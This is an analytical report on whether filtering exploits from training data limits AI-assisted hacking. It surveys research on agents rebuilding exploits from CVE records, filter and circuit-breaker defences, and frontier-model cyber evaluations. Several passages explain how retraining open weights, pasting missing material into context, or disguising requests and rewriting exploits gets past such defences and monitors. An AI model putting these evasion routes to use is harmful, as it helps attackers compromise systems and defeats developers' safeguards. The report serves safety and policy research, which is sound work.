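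The dispute over copying hardly matters for judging a training-data filter. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so their exploits could not have been in its training data, yet GPT-4 exploited nine of them. It either worked out those attacks from the descriptions or retrieved existing exploits, and filtering published exploits for these flaws out of the training data would have made no difference.

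Rohlf's broader conclusion, that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex or novel flaws, was fair in April 2024 but is now out of date. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes two agents that attacked a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. No public exploit existed, so the agents worked from the source code, a debugger and trial and error. Both found ways to read and change the program's memory at will, and solved most of the challenges in under an hour each.

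### From a description to the full source code

An attacker without a public exploit still has the other material published when a flaw is disclosed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, measured how much each piece helps. They chose 100 flaws in open-source web applications and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for a proof of concept (PoC), first with only the description, then with the patch added, and then with the full source files that the patch changed. The models could not run anything or search the web in these first tests. A flaw counted as a success only if the model produced a working PoC in all three attempts.

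| Material given to the model | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and changed files | 21% | 34% |
| The same, plus the relevant functions from the rest of the application | 38% | 54% |
| Added context, guided reasoning, worked examples and feedback | 68% | 72% |

Of the eight descriptions that were enough by themselves, three spelled out how to exploit the flaw. The other five named the cause precisely, including the component and the input at fault, and concerned applications with no further defences. Most CVE descriptions are less helpful.

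Missing information caused most of the failures. When the models failed despite having the description, patch and changed files, more than 80% of the cases lacked what Zhao and colleagues call navigation context, the route from a page any visitor can open to the faulty code. A public exploit contains that route, but anyone willing to trace it can also find it in the application's source code. Zhao and colleagues did so by hand for the fourth row of the table, but current agents can search a code base themselves.

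The last row matters most to attackers. Two ordinary models from early 2025, given enough context and a chance to correct their mistakes, produced a PoC for about 70% of the flaws without receiving the published exploit. Some of the flaws dated back to 2017, so memory may have helped a little, but it can't have helped much, because the same models succeeded on only 8% from the descriptions.

### Rebuilding exploits in bulk

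*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that automates the whole process. It starts from a CVE number and collects the vulnerable source code, the patch, and any advisories and PoCs that the CVE record links to. One group of agents installs the vulnerable software, another writes an exploit, and a third writes a test to confirm that the exploit works. Other agents review the results and reject shortcuts, such as attacking a mock-up of the program.

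The researchers ran CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of the OpenAI models it uses. With up to three runs per CVE, it reproduced 428 (51%), at an average of $2.77 per CVE. The researchers in Dang and colleagues' study had spent hours per flaw doing similar work by hand.

To find out which material mattered, Ullah and colleagues took 15 CVEs that the system could reliably reproduce with everything available, and removed parts of the record:

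| Material removed | CVEs reproduced, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Advisory and PoC | 11 |
| Patch | 10 |
| Everything except the description | 9 |

These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that PoC code gives the strongest guidance. Removing the patch hurt performance slightly more than removing the advisory and PoC together, though a difference of one CVE is meaningless. The results are better explained by overlap between the sources. If one is missing, the system can often get the same information from another, and in this easy sample the description alone was usually enough.

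One case shows how a patch can overlap with a PoC. The flaw let an attacker crash a Python library by giving it an input with too many nested brackets. When the researchers withheld the advisory and its PoC, CVE-GENIE looked at the patch, where the developers had included a test to check that the bug did not return. The test contained nearly the same input as the PoC. The system finished in 9 minutes for $0.67. With only the description, it needed two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50.

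The results for the full set are harder to interpret because the paper gives two sets of figures that don't fit together well. Adding up its results for the 25 most common types of flaw gives a success rate of 56% (178 of 319) when a PoC was available and 43% (117 of 271) when it was not. But the paper's text states that 231 of the 428 reproduced CVEs had no PoC, and that about 49% of the whole set had none, which would imply that CVE-GENIE did better without a PoC. Flaws with published PoCs may also differ from the rest in other ways. By either set of figures, the system reproduced more than 40% of the flaws that had no PoC.

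Agents can exploit some flaws with even less information than a CVE record. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a running web application, its source code, and the general type and code location of a flaw, but no advisory, patch or exploit. The agents exploited 12 of 40 critical flaws (30%), compared with 10% for agents that saw only the running application. The locations were unusually accurate because the researchers had worked them out from patches, advisories and public exploits. A real attacker might get a similar hint from gossip. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a first-hand account in which agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch.

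### Giving agents a library

Some researchers have built collections of attack material for agents to consult and compared the agents' results with and without them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the clearest comparison in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, testing agents on 70 known web vulnerabilities with and without a library of verified PoC templates. If an agent failed to recognise the flaw, the researchers told it the CVE number before asking for an exploit, so the exploitation results don't depend on whether the agent found the flaw.

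| Agent and model | Exploited without library | Exploited with library |
|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 43 of 70 (61%) | 57 of 70 (81%) |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 38 of 70 (54%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 39 of 70 (56%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 31 of 70 (44%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

The gain was 20 to 23 percentage points every time. When Yu and colleagues tried five different agents on 50 of the flaws, the gain varied more, from 4 additional successes to 12. The test flaws came from well-known public collections, so the models' training data probably included exploits for many of them. As with KEX-bench, the models still did better when given the code than when relying on their training alone.

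The library also helped agents identify the flaw they were facing. They named the right CVE for more than 80% of the targets with it, compared with about half without it. A public exploit therefore helps an attacker who doesn't yet know which flaw to exploit. KEX-bench can't measure this benefit because its agents already know the flaw.

A library can also make success more dependable. In one task that *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) examined, agents had to exploit a known flaw in a web server. Some agents without a PoC library succeeded, but their logs showed that the model had guessed the right attack by luck. An agent with the library succeeded every time, almost regardless of which model it used. This dependability matters much more to an attacker who has only one chance before a defender notices than to one who can practise on a copy of the target.

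A library of exploits for other flaws is far less useful. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) gave agents 1,298 write-ups of hacking-competition problems, none from the competition that supplied the 200 test problems. The write-ups raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 19% to 21%, or 22% with a better search method, while GPT-4.1's score fell from 13.5% to 11.5%. Each change amounts to a handful of problems and could be chance. With 135 short attack scripts instead of the write-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16% of the problems, fewer than with no library.

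Poor retrieval may be part of the reason. The system rated fewer than half of the documents it fetched as relevant, and most of the advice it wrote from them failed a check for invented content. Stronger models might learn more from related examples. But the contrast with Yu and colleagues' results suggests that an attacker gains most from an exploit for the particular flaw being targeted, and that exploits for other flaws are a poor substitute.

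The makers of these libraries had already collected and sorted the contents, whereas an agent searching the web has to find the right page and avoid the false PoCs that followed disclosures such as React2Shell. None of these three experiments tested live search. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) comes closer to real conditions, with a system that downloads exploits from GitHub and packages each one with the software it needs and a manual. The system packaged 63.5% of 1,825 repositories. In a smaller test on 30 well-known CVEs, it packaged 89% of the repositories, and its exploitation success rate was 63%. Many public exploits, though far from all, can therefore be used without a person repairing them.

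### When the patch is enough

How much a public exploit adds seems to depend most on whether the model has the target's source code. A model with the source, a patch and a copy of the program to practise on can often work out the information in a public exploit for itself. Web applications and programming libraries fit this description well. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the CVEs in libraries and frameworks, but only 18% of those in desktop applications. In KEX-bench, none of the 20 Windows kernel tasks was easy for any model without a PoC. For closed or very complex software, a published exploit can supply knowledge that a model would struggle to work out.

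How much a public exploit adds also depends on the attacker's aim. From a patch, a capable model can usually find the faulty code and often cause a crash, which may be all an attacker needs to take a service offline. Taking control of a kernel requires more than a crash, and the PoC raised Opus 4.6's success at this on Linux from 56% to 92%. When the exploit is a short request to a web page, triggering the flaw may be almost all an attacker has to do to profit from it.

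In the easier cases, a published exploit mostly saves money and time. In CVE-GENIE's test it saved only a few dollars and some minutes per target, but that could add up for a criminal working through hundreds of flaws. The saving will shrink as models become cheaper and better.

Publishing an exploit can therefore still help attackers who use AI, especially against complicated software. These experiments suggest that giving a model the exploit works better than relying on its memory, even for flaws it could have read about in training. Because the models were unfiltered, the experiments can't show whether filtering would make a model less able to understand the exploit or the patch.

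## Can a filtered model use what it looks up?

A filtered model can use text that its developer kept out of training, at least when the text states the answer directly. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers trained models without material related to biological threats, confirmed that the models lacked the knowledge, and then gave them the missing text. The models answered questions about it well.

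There is less evidence on exploits. The closest case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model whose developer removed security data from the later stages of training. It still solved 81% of tasks in an exploit-writing test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

### Training models without the biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. It measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts in the field.

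Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms, which another language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, which cleared about 92% of the main collection. In the second stage, a small classifier removed the remaining documents that it classified as being about the subject. The procedure used less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

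The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, removing 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5% there. The researchers trained models from scratch on data from each version of the filter and on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

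A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

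### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on two passes through the documents on biological threats, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. This training took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

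The effect of filtering also lasted through harmless retraining. Companies often train an open-weight model further on their own documents, which can accidentally remove a safeguard. When the researchers retrained their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve, but an alternative safeguard added after the original training quickly stopped working.

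They warn that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect that finding good training material will be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Exploits for retraining a filtered model are easy to find. Exploit-DB and Metasploit are free, large and already sorted, and people maintain the Metasploit modules so that they keep working. Filtered models' resistance to retraining is the best result in favour of filtering, but it depends partly on training material being scarce. Retraining a model with trillions of weights would still cost far more than retraining one with 6.9 billion, so most attackers would probably paste the exploit they need into the prompt instead.

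### Giving back the missing text

To imitate retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were supposed to be ones an expert could answer without help, but that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the abstract ("closed-book") and once with it in context ("open-book").

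Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well when given the abstracts. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to extract information from a paragraph.

The researchers then combined filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training. It adjusts a model so that its internal processing breaks down on harmful text but works normally on other text. Models with both protections failed to answer correctly even when the answer was in the abstract. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then supplied the abstract. The table summarises the results.

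| Model | Without help | After retraining | With the missing text | After retraining, with the missing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Answers many questions | Answers many questions | Answers well | Answers well |
| Filtered | Near chance on the harder test | Well below the unfiltered model | Answers well | Answers well |
| Filtered, with circuit breaking | Low | Low | Fails | Answers well |

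An attacker who has a model's weights can do everything in the last column, so these defences make misusing open-weight models more work but don't prevent it.

The open-book test was easy by design, because the answer was always in the abstract. It doesn't measure whether a filtered model could combine several papers, notice a mistake in one or plan an experiment. Using an exploit is often more like those tasks. In KEX-bench, weaker models couldn't adapt a PoC to a new target even when they were given the complete code.

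A footnote in the paper played down the danger of retrieval, saying a model would add little because people could use the same search tool themselves. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers, took this back in autumn 2026, writing that the footnote relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien can program but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that run experiments day and night.

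An attacker who can read a proof-of-concept exploit may still gain a lot from an agent that builds, runs and fixes it. O'Brien now says that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or supply the filtered material in context. In O'Brien's view, a robust solution would have to stop a model from learning the material later and from reasoning about it in context, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

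### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Anthropic's own filter had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues tested it on WMDP questions about chemical and biological weapons, where random guessing again gives 25%. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8% without a significant loss on tests of useful knowledge. Anthropic described this as a 33% reduction because the score fell by 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. The experiments did not include retraining the model or giving it the missing text.

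Chen and colleagues showed how hard it is to tell whether a filter is good. The classifier that did best on labelled examples was a large model with written instructions. When they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the benefit of filtering disappeared, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. An exploit filter could have the same problem, since a single page may contain an advisory, a fix and attack code.

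Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, publicly explained why the company had judged filtering a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering has an unusual advantage, since an attacker gains nothing by tricking a model or stealing its weights if the model lacks information about the dangerous subject.

Removing only the most specific material had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Broader filters had mixed results, and Wei thought effective ones would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to filter that kind of data too, but this didn't give it enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen what users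 ask and what the model writes, partly because it can update them when someone finds a way past them.

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but asked for the evidence behind it. O'Brien wanted to know whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which had prevented most of the damage to general biology in O'Brien's own work. O'Brien also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or required models to carry out long tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's account doesn't include these details, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering failed or the company stopped before finding a good filter.

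Other readers pointed out that some of Wei's reasons were predictions. That is a fair criticism of what Wei said about the downsides of a broader filter, but the prediction about models doing their own research has held up well for exploits. CVE-GENIE, for example, gathered the advisories and patches it needed by itself.

Wei also said the balance could differ for subjects with little legitimate use. Security teams use exploits every day, so exploits are not such a subject.

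O'Brien's strongest reply was that, for open-weight models, filtering is the most promising protection that would last after release. Anthropic can do without a filter because it runs its models itself and can screen every conversation. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, and refusal training is easy to undo.

### Would monitoring make the filter unnecessary?

A participant in the discussion of Wei's account made a more general argument against filtering. Even if a filter removed all dangerous knowledge from the model and nothing useful, the model could still find the dangerous material with a search tool and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to use its tools that way, or monitor what it reads and writes. But a developer who can do either reliably can also stop an unfiltered model from misusing what it remembers, and so doesn't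 need a filter.

Whether the argument works depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can inspect requests, block search results and suspend accounts. An attacker can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the developer has none of these controls.

The argument is correct for a hosted model with perfect monitoring. But real monitoring misses some attacks, and the argument overlooks that a filter could help catch them. An attacker with an unfiltered model might disguise a request as ordinary debugging and rely on what the model remembers. With a filtered model, the attacker may also have to supply the exploit through a channel the developer can watch, where a monitor could recognise well-known attack code.

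The table gives an example with invented figures. Attackers make 1,000 attempts. Of the attempts that get past any monitor, 50% succeed with the unfiltered model and 45% with the filtered model and a pasted exploit.

| Situation | Successes, unfiltered | Successes, filtered | Prevented by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, monitor stops every attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted, monitor stops 90% of attempts, and half of the rest if they contain an exploit | 50 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
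| Open-weight, no monitor | 500 | 450 | 50 |

The second row probably overstates the filter's benefit. Attackers can rewrite an exploit so that a monitor doesn't recognise it. They can also supply only a patch, which a developer can hardly block without disrupting ordinary software maintenance. Many attackers would paste in the exploit even with an unfiltered model, because that works better than relying on the model's memory. A monitor that blocks every pasted exploit would also block security teams testing their own systems.

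The argument fails for open-weight models because the developer can't monitor retrieval. A filter is therefore more valuable than it would be alongside a good monitor, but it still prevents only 50 of the 500 successes in the example. The same applies to a hosted model whose weights have been stolen, so a company has a reason to consider filtering even if it trusts its monitoring.

A company that hosts its model could filter it and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. This works only because a filtered model can use what it looks up. An open-weight release doesn't give the developer this option.

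### Token-level filtering and DETER

Two methods from 2026 are meant to make removed knowledge harder to restore. In January, Rathi and Radford published a filter that works on tokens instead of whole documents. One version replaces the unwanted tokens with a placeholder, and the model isn't trained to predict them, so it can still learn from the rest of the document. This could suit security writing, where a filter might remove an article's attack code but keep its explanation of how to fix the flaw.

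In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER* and trained models to be bad at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the 20% of the training text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

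To measure resistance, the researchers retrained each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. It also includes RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

| Weights in the model | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
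| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER multiplied the necessary retraining by about 20, compared with about 2 for the token filter. DETER's advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

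In absolute terms, though, these amounts of text are small. Two million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the text that the largest model was trained on, and the 100,000 tokens that undid the document filter would fit in a single book. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model knew the facts. A model can probably get better at predicting papers by picking up their vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts.

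DETER also damaged some related knowledge. At the largest model size, it hurt performance on biology questions more than the document filter did, but less than the token filter and RMU did. The subject closest to exploit writing is programming, and developers are much less willing to damage a model's programming ability than its knowledge of biology.

Both methods are meant to resist retraining, and the results don't show whether an attacker could get around them by supplying the missing text. DETER might help here because it makes a model worse at predicting medical text even when the earlier part of the same text is in its context. It may therefore weaken the model's ability to use text it is given as well as its recall, as circuit breaking does. Only an open-book test like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would settle this.

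### From biology to exploits

Some of the biology results should apply to exploits too. Filtering can keep a model from memorizing rare, specific facts, such as which request triggers a particular flaw. Supplying the missing document gives the model those facts. Someone who has the weights can both retrain the model and supply documents.

A filter is also weaker for exploits than for laboratory methods, mainly because a model can run code and see at once whether it works. If a filtered model misreads a PoC, the program fails, the error message gives a clue, and the model can try again within seconds. If it misreads a laboratory method, a person has to buy materials and carry out the work, and may wait days to learn that it failed, without finding out why. The agents in *Patch-to-PoC* already worked by trial and error, so a filtered model could start with a poor understanding of a flaw and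 still trigger it.

A biology filter can remove much of the specialised knowledge around a threat without hurting most users, but much of the skill behind exploit writing is ordinary programming. That skill is among the main things AI developers sell, so a filter that removed it would ruin the product.

Filtering could work better against exploits than it did in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, because those questions only required reading, while taking over a machine can require a long series of precise steps. A model that has never learned from any exploit might follow a PoC's code line by line but not understand why the steps come in that order, and so be unable to adapt them to a new target. Feedback from a debugger may not make up for this on hard targets, where a failed attempt often produces only a crash.

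### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as the company trained it further. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in a general text collection used after pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

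The company then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to run its own code on the target with the usual defences on. Within three attempts, a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

The removal thus prevented about one success in ten and doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. A defender with thousands of systems would welcome that, but an attacker who fails against one target can move on to another. The released model was also still much better at these tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal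 than making the model harmless.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about exploits in pretraining. The result therefore doesn't test a pretraining filter, which might have had a larger effect. The model also lost both reading material and practice, and the scores don't show which loss mattered more.

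The test Maier describes doesn't measure retrieval either. The source code and a hint already gave the agent much of what it needed, and Maier doesn't mention web access.

A British test came closer to real conditions. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released Kimi model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that the models had no internet connection but had the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers. Kali normally comes with Metasploit and a copy of the Exploit-DB archive, so a model can have a large collection of public exploits available offline.

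Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42. Removing security data from the later stages of training therefore did not stop Kimi from breaking into networks with ordinary tools. The test did not include a version of Kimi that had kept the security data, so it didn't measure how much better that version would have done.

None of these studies gave exploits to a model that had never learned from any. A proper test would need two models that differ only in whether exploits were filtered from their training data, each attempting the same attacks with and without the public exploit. If the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered one when given the exploit, the filter would have little value against attackers who can search. If a large gap remained, training on exploits would be teaching models something they can't get from a document in context.

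*Deep Ignorance* used this design for biology, with small models that each cost about $20,000 to train, by one estimate. Models of that size would probably be useless for exploits, since even the 31-billion-weight model in KEX-bench could make almost no use of a PoC. A useful test would require training a much larger model from scratch twice, which few organisations outside the leading AI companies can afford.

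## Does training on many exploits teach a skill that retrieval cannot supply?

Training on thousands of exploits may teach a model how to build new ones, and an attacker couldn't replace that skill by pasting a single exploit into the prompt. This is the best argument for filtering public material, but the evidence for it is weak. Some models that Anthropic deliberately did not train on cyber tasks were worse at building exploits than its Mythos models of the same period. But exploit code was not filtered out of their training data, and they differed from the Mythos models in other ways.

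### Why one exploit may not be enough

Retrieval may give an attacker everything they need if a flaw already has a public exploit. For a new flaw, the model can only retrieve exploits for other flaws, and it has to recognise which are similar, work out why each step was necessary and adapt the steps to a different program. A model trained on thousands of exploits might do this more reliably, just as a model trained on millions of ordinary programs can write new ones.

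Some of the retrieval experiments fit this argument, because they show that a model can have related material without being able to use it. The weaker models in KEX-bench had the complete PoC but could not redirect it to a new target. In CRAKEN, write-ups of other problems hardly helped. But the stronger models in KEX-bench may have succeeded because they were better programmers, not because they had learned more from exploits.

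AI models can already help develop attacks on new flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that the company developed with an unreleased model, using flaws the model had helped it find. They include attacks on the Chrome and Safari browsers that need one click from the victim, a way past Android's lock screen, and a way to run code on Linux machines without any user action. The model could not have retrieved finished exploits for these flaws, because they were still undiscovered.

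A model could have acquired this ability by reading exploits, by learning to program and reason well in general, or by practising attacks during reinforcement learning. A pretraining filter affects only the first of these. If the ability comes mostly from general programming, the filter will do little, and if it comes mostly from practice, a developer can leave out the practice without filtering any text.

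### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found a series of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic then had it try several hundred times to turn them into exploits, and it succeeded twice. Those exploits worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

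Such differences could be hard to see on older tests because the best models already scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gaps in exploitation were much easier to see on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Anthropic has tried to hold back this ability in some of its models. It experimented with selectively reducing cyber capability while training Claude Opus 4.7, and it left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports on the model's abilities and safety, attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. It also compares Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered stronger at cyber tasks. The company turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so the scores reflect the models' ability rather than their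 willingness to comply.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits on about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control in 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, average score out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
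| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The OSS-Fuzz test most clearly separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Each model received up-to-date open-source software and an entry point for feeding it inputs, but no hint about where a flaw might be. It had to find a flaw and do as much with it as it could, from crashing the program to redirecting its execution. Opus 5 caused at least a crash almost as often as Mythos 5 did, but completed less than a third as many exploits.

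That comparison rests on 17 complete exploits across both models. Even if the two models had succeeded on entirely different targets, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 only about 5% of the time, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Both models failed to complete an exploit on more than 98% of the targets.

The Firefox test shows a larger gap at the last step. Opus 5 completed the exploit in 60% of the attempts in which it gained at least partial control, compared with 98% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 gained partial control nearly as often as Mythos 5. Because both models were given crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered, this result is better understood as evidence of similar skill at an early stage of exploitation than as evidence of similar skill at finding vulnerabilities, which is how Anthropic interprets it.

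A few easy bugs may also explain much of the Firefox result. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of complete exploits fell to 4.4% when Anthropic excluded the two easiest bugs. If the same was true of Mythos 5, its lead over Opus 5 may mostly reflect how reliably it recognised and exploited those two bugs.

On ExploitBench, where the models received the patch for each flaw, Opus 5 completed three-quarters as many exploits as Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each run was limited to two hours, but the commentator thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that the gap was wider when runs could last six hours. Small differences on ExploitGym are hard to trust because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

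CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, requires a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't remember the solutions or look them up. Mythos 5 did better here as well, but Anthropic used only nine of the challenges, so the gap of 13 percentage points amounts to little more than one challenge.

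The UK AI Security Institute, however, tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5, according to results that Anthropic reproduces in the card. Opus 5 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. On a newer network with some basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, but its average was lower than that of Mythos 5.

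Those networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker could succeed by finding these weaknesses and using them in the right order. Building a difficult new exploit was probably less important. Any skill Opus 5 lacked would therefore matter most against well-maintained targets, such as up-to-date browsers, and least against the neglected networks that many criminals attack.

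The difference between finding and exploiting flaws also matters to defenders, who have to find a flaw to repair it but rarely need a complete exploit. Opus 5's safeguards reflect this difference. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but SecurityWeek reports that the safeguards block exploit generation and penetration testing. A training method that weakened only a model's ability to exploit flaws would be especially useful for open-weight models, whose users can leave out such safeguards.

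### Why the gap does not measure a filter

Press coverage and commentary have linked the gap to the missing cyber training. SecurityWeek describes the gap as deliberate on Anthropic's part, and thezvi thinks avoiding relevant training is part of the explanation. That is plausible, but we can learn little from it about filtering public exploits.

Anthropic left out deliberate training on cyber tasks, which is different from filtering text out of the pretraining data. The card's description of the training data lists public material from the internet and several cleaning methods, including deduplication and document classification, but does not mention removing exploits. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so it may well have learned from most of the exploits published by then.

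The result could even count against a filter. If Opus 5 was trained on the same exploits as Mythos 5 and still built fewer of its own, training on them was not enough to produce the skill. This too is speculative, because the two models may not have been trained on the same text, and the card's cyber section does not describe how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Mythos 5 may not have had any special cyber training.

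The two models also differ in general ability. According to thezvi, Mythos-class models are larger, and Opus 5 is a cheaper model that can match them on many everyday tasks. A larger model may be better at keeping track of the precise steps in an exploit, regardless of the text it was trained on.

Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 gives a better idea of how much general improvement can do, because Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, eight weeks before the one for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 built 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and 22 on the Firefox test, while Opus 5 built 99 and 131. Both increases are larger than the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Keeping cyber tasks out of training therefore did not prevent a large rise in the ability to build exploits.

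Training on exploits may still be important despite that rise. Both Opus models probably learned from public exploits in pretraining, and a model that reasons better may make better use of that training. Filtering out the exploits might have made the rise smaller, but comparing unfiltered models can't show by how much.

The next releases complicate the comparison further. On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was still far ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. The card's summary of those results does not state whether Anthropic had again left cyber tasks out of training.

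If the company kept to its earlier policy, Opus 5.5 caught up with the leading Mythos model within a month without special cyber training. That would suggest that leaving out this training causes only a short delay. If the company dropped the policy, the jump may show how much cyber training adds, but the cause would still be uncertain because Opus 5.5 also improved at programming and reasoning in general.

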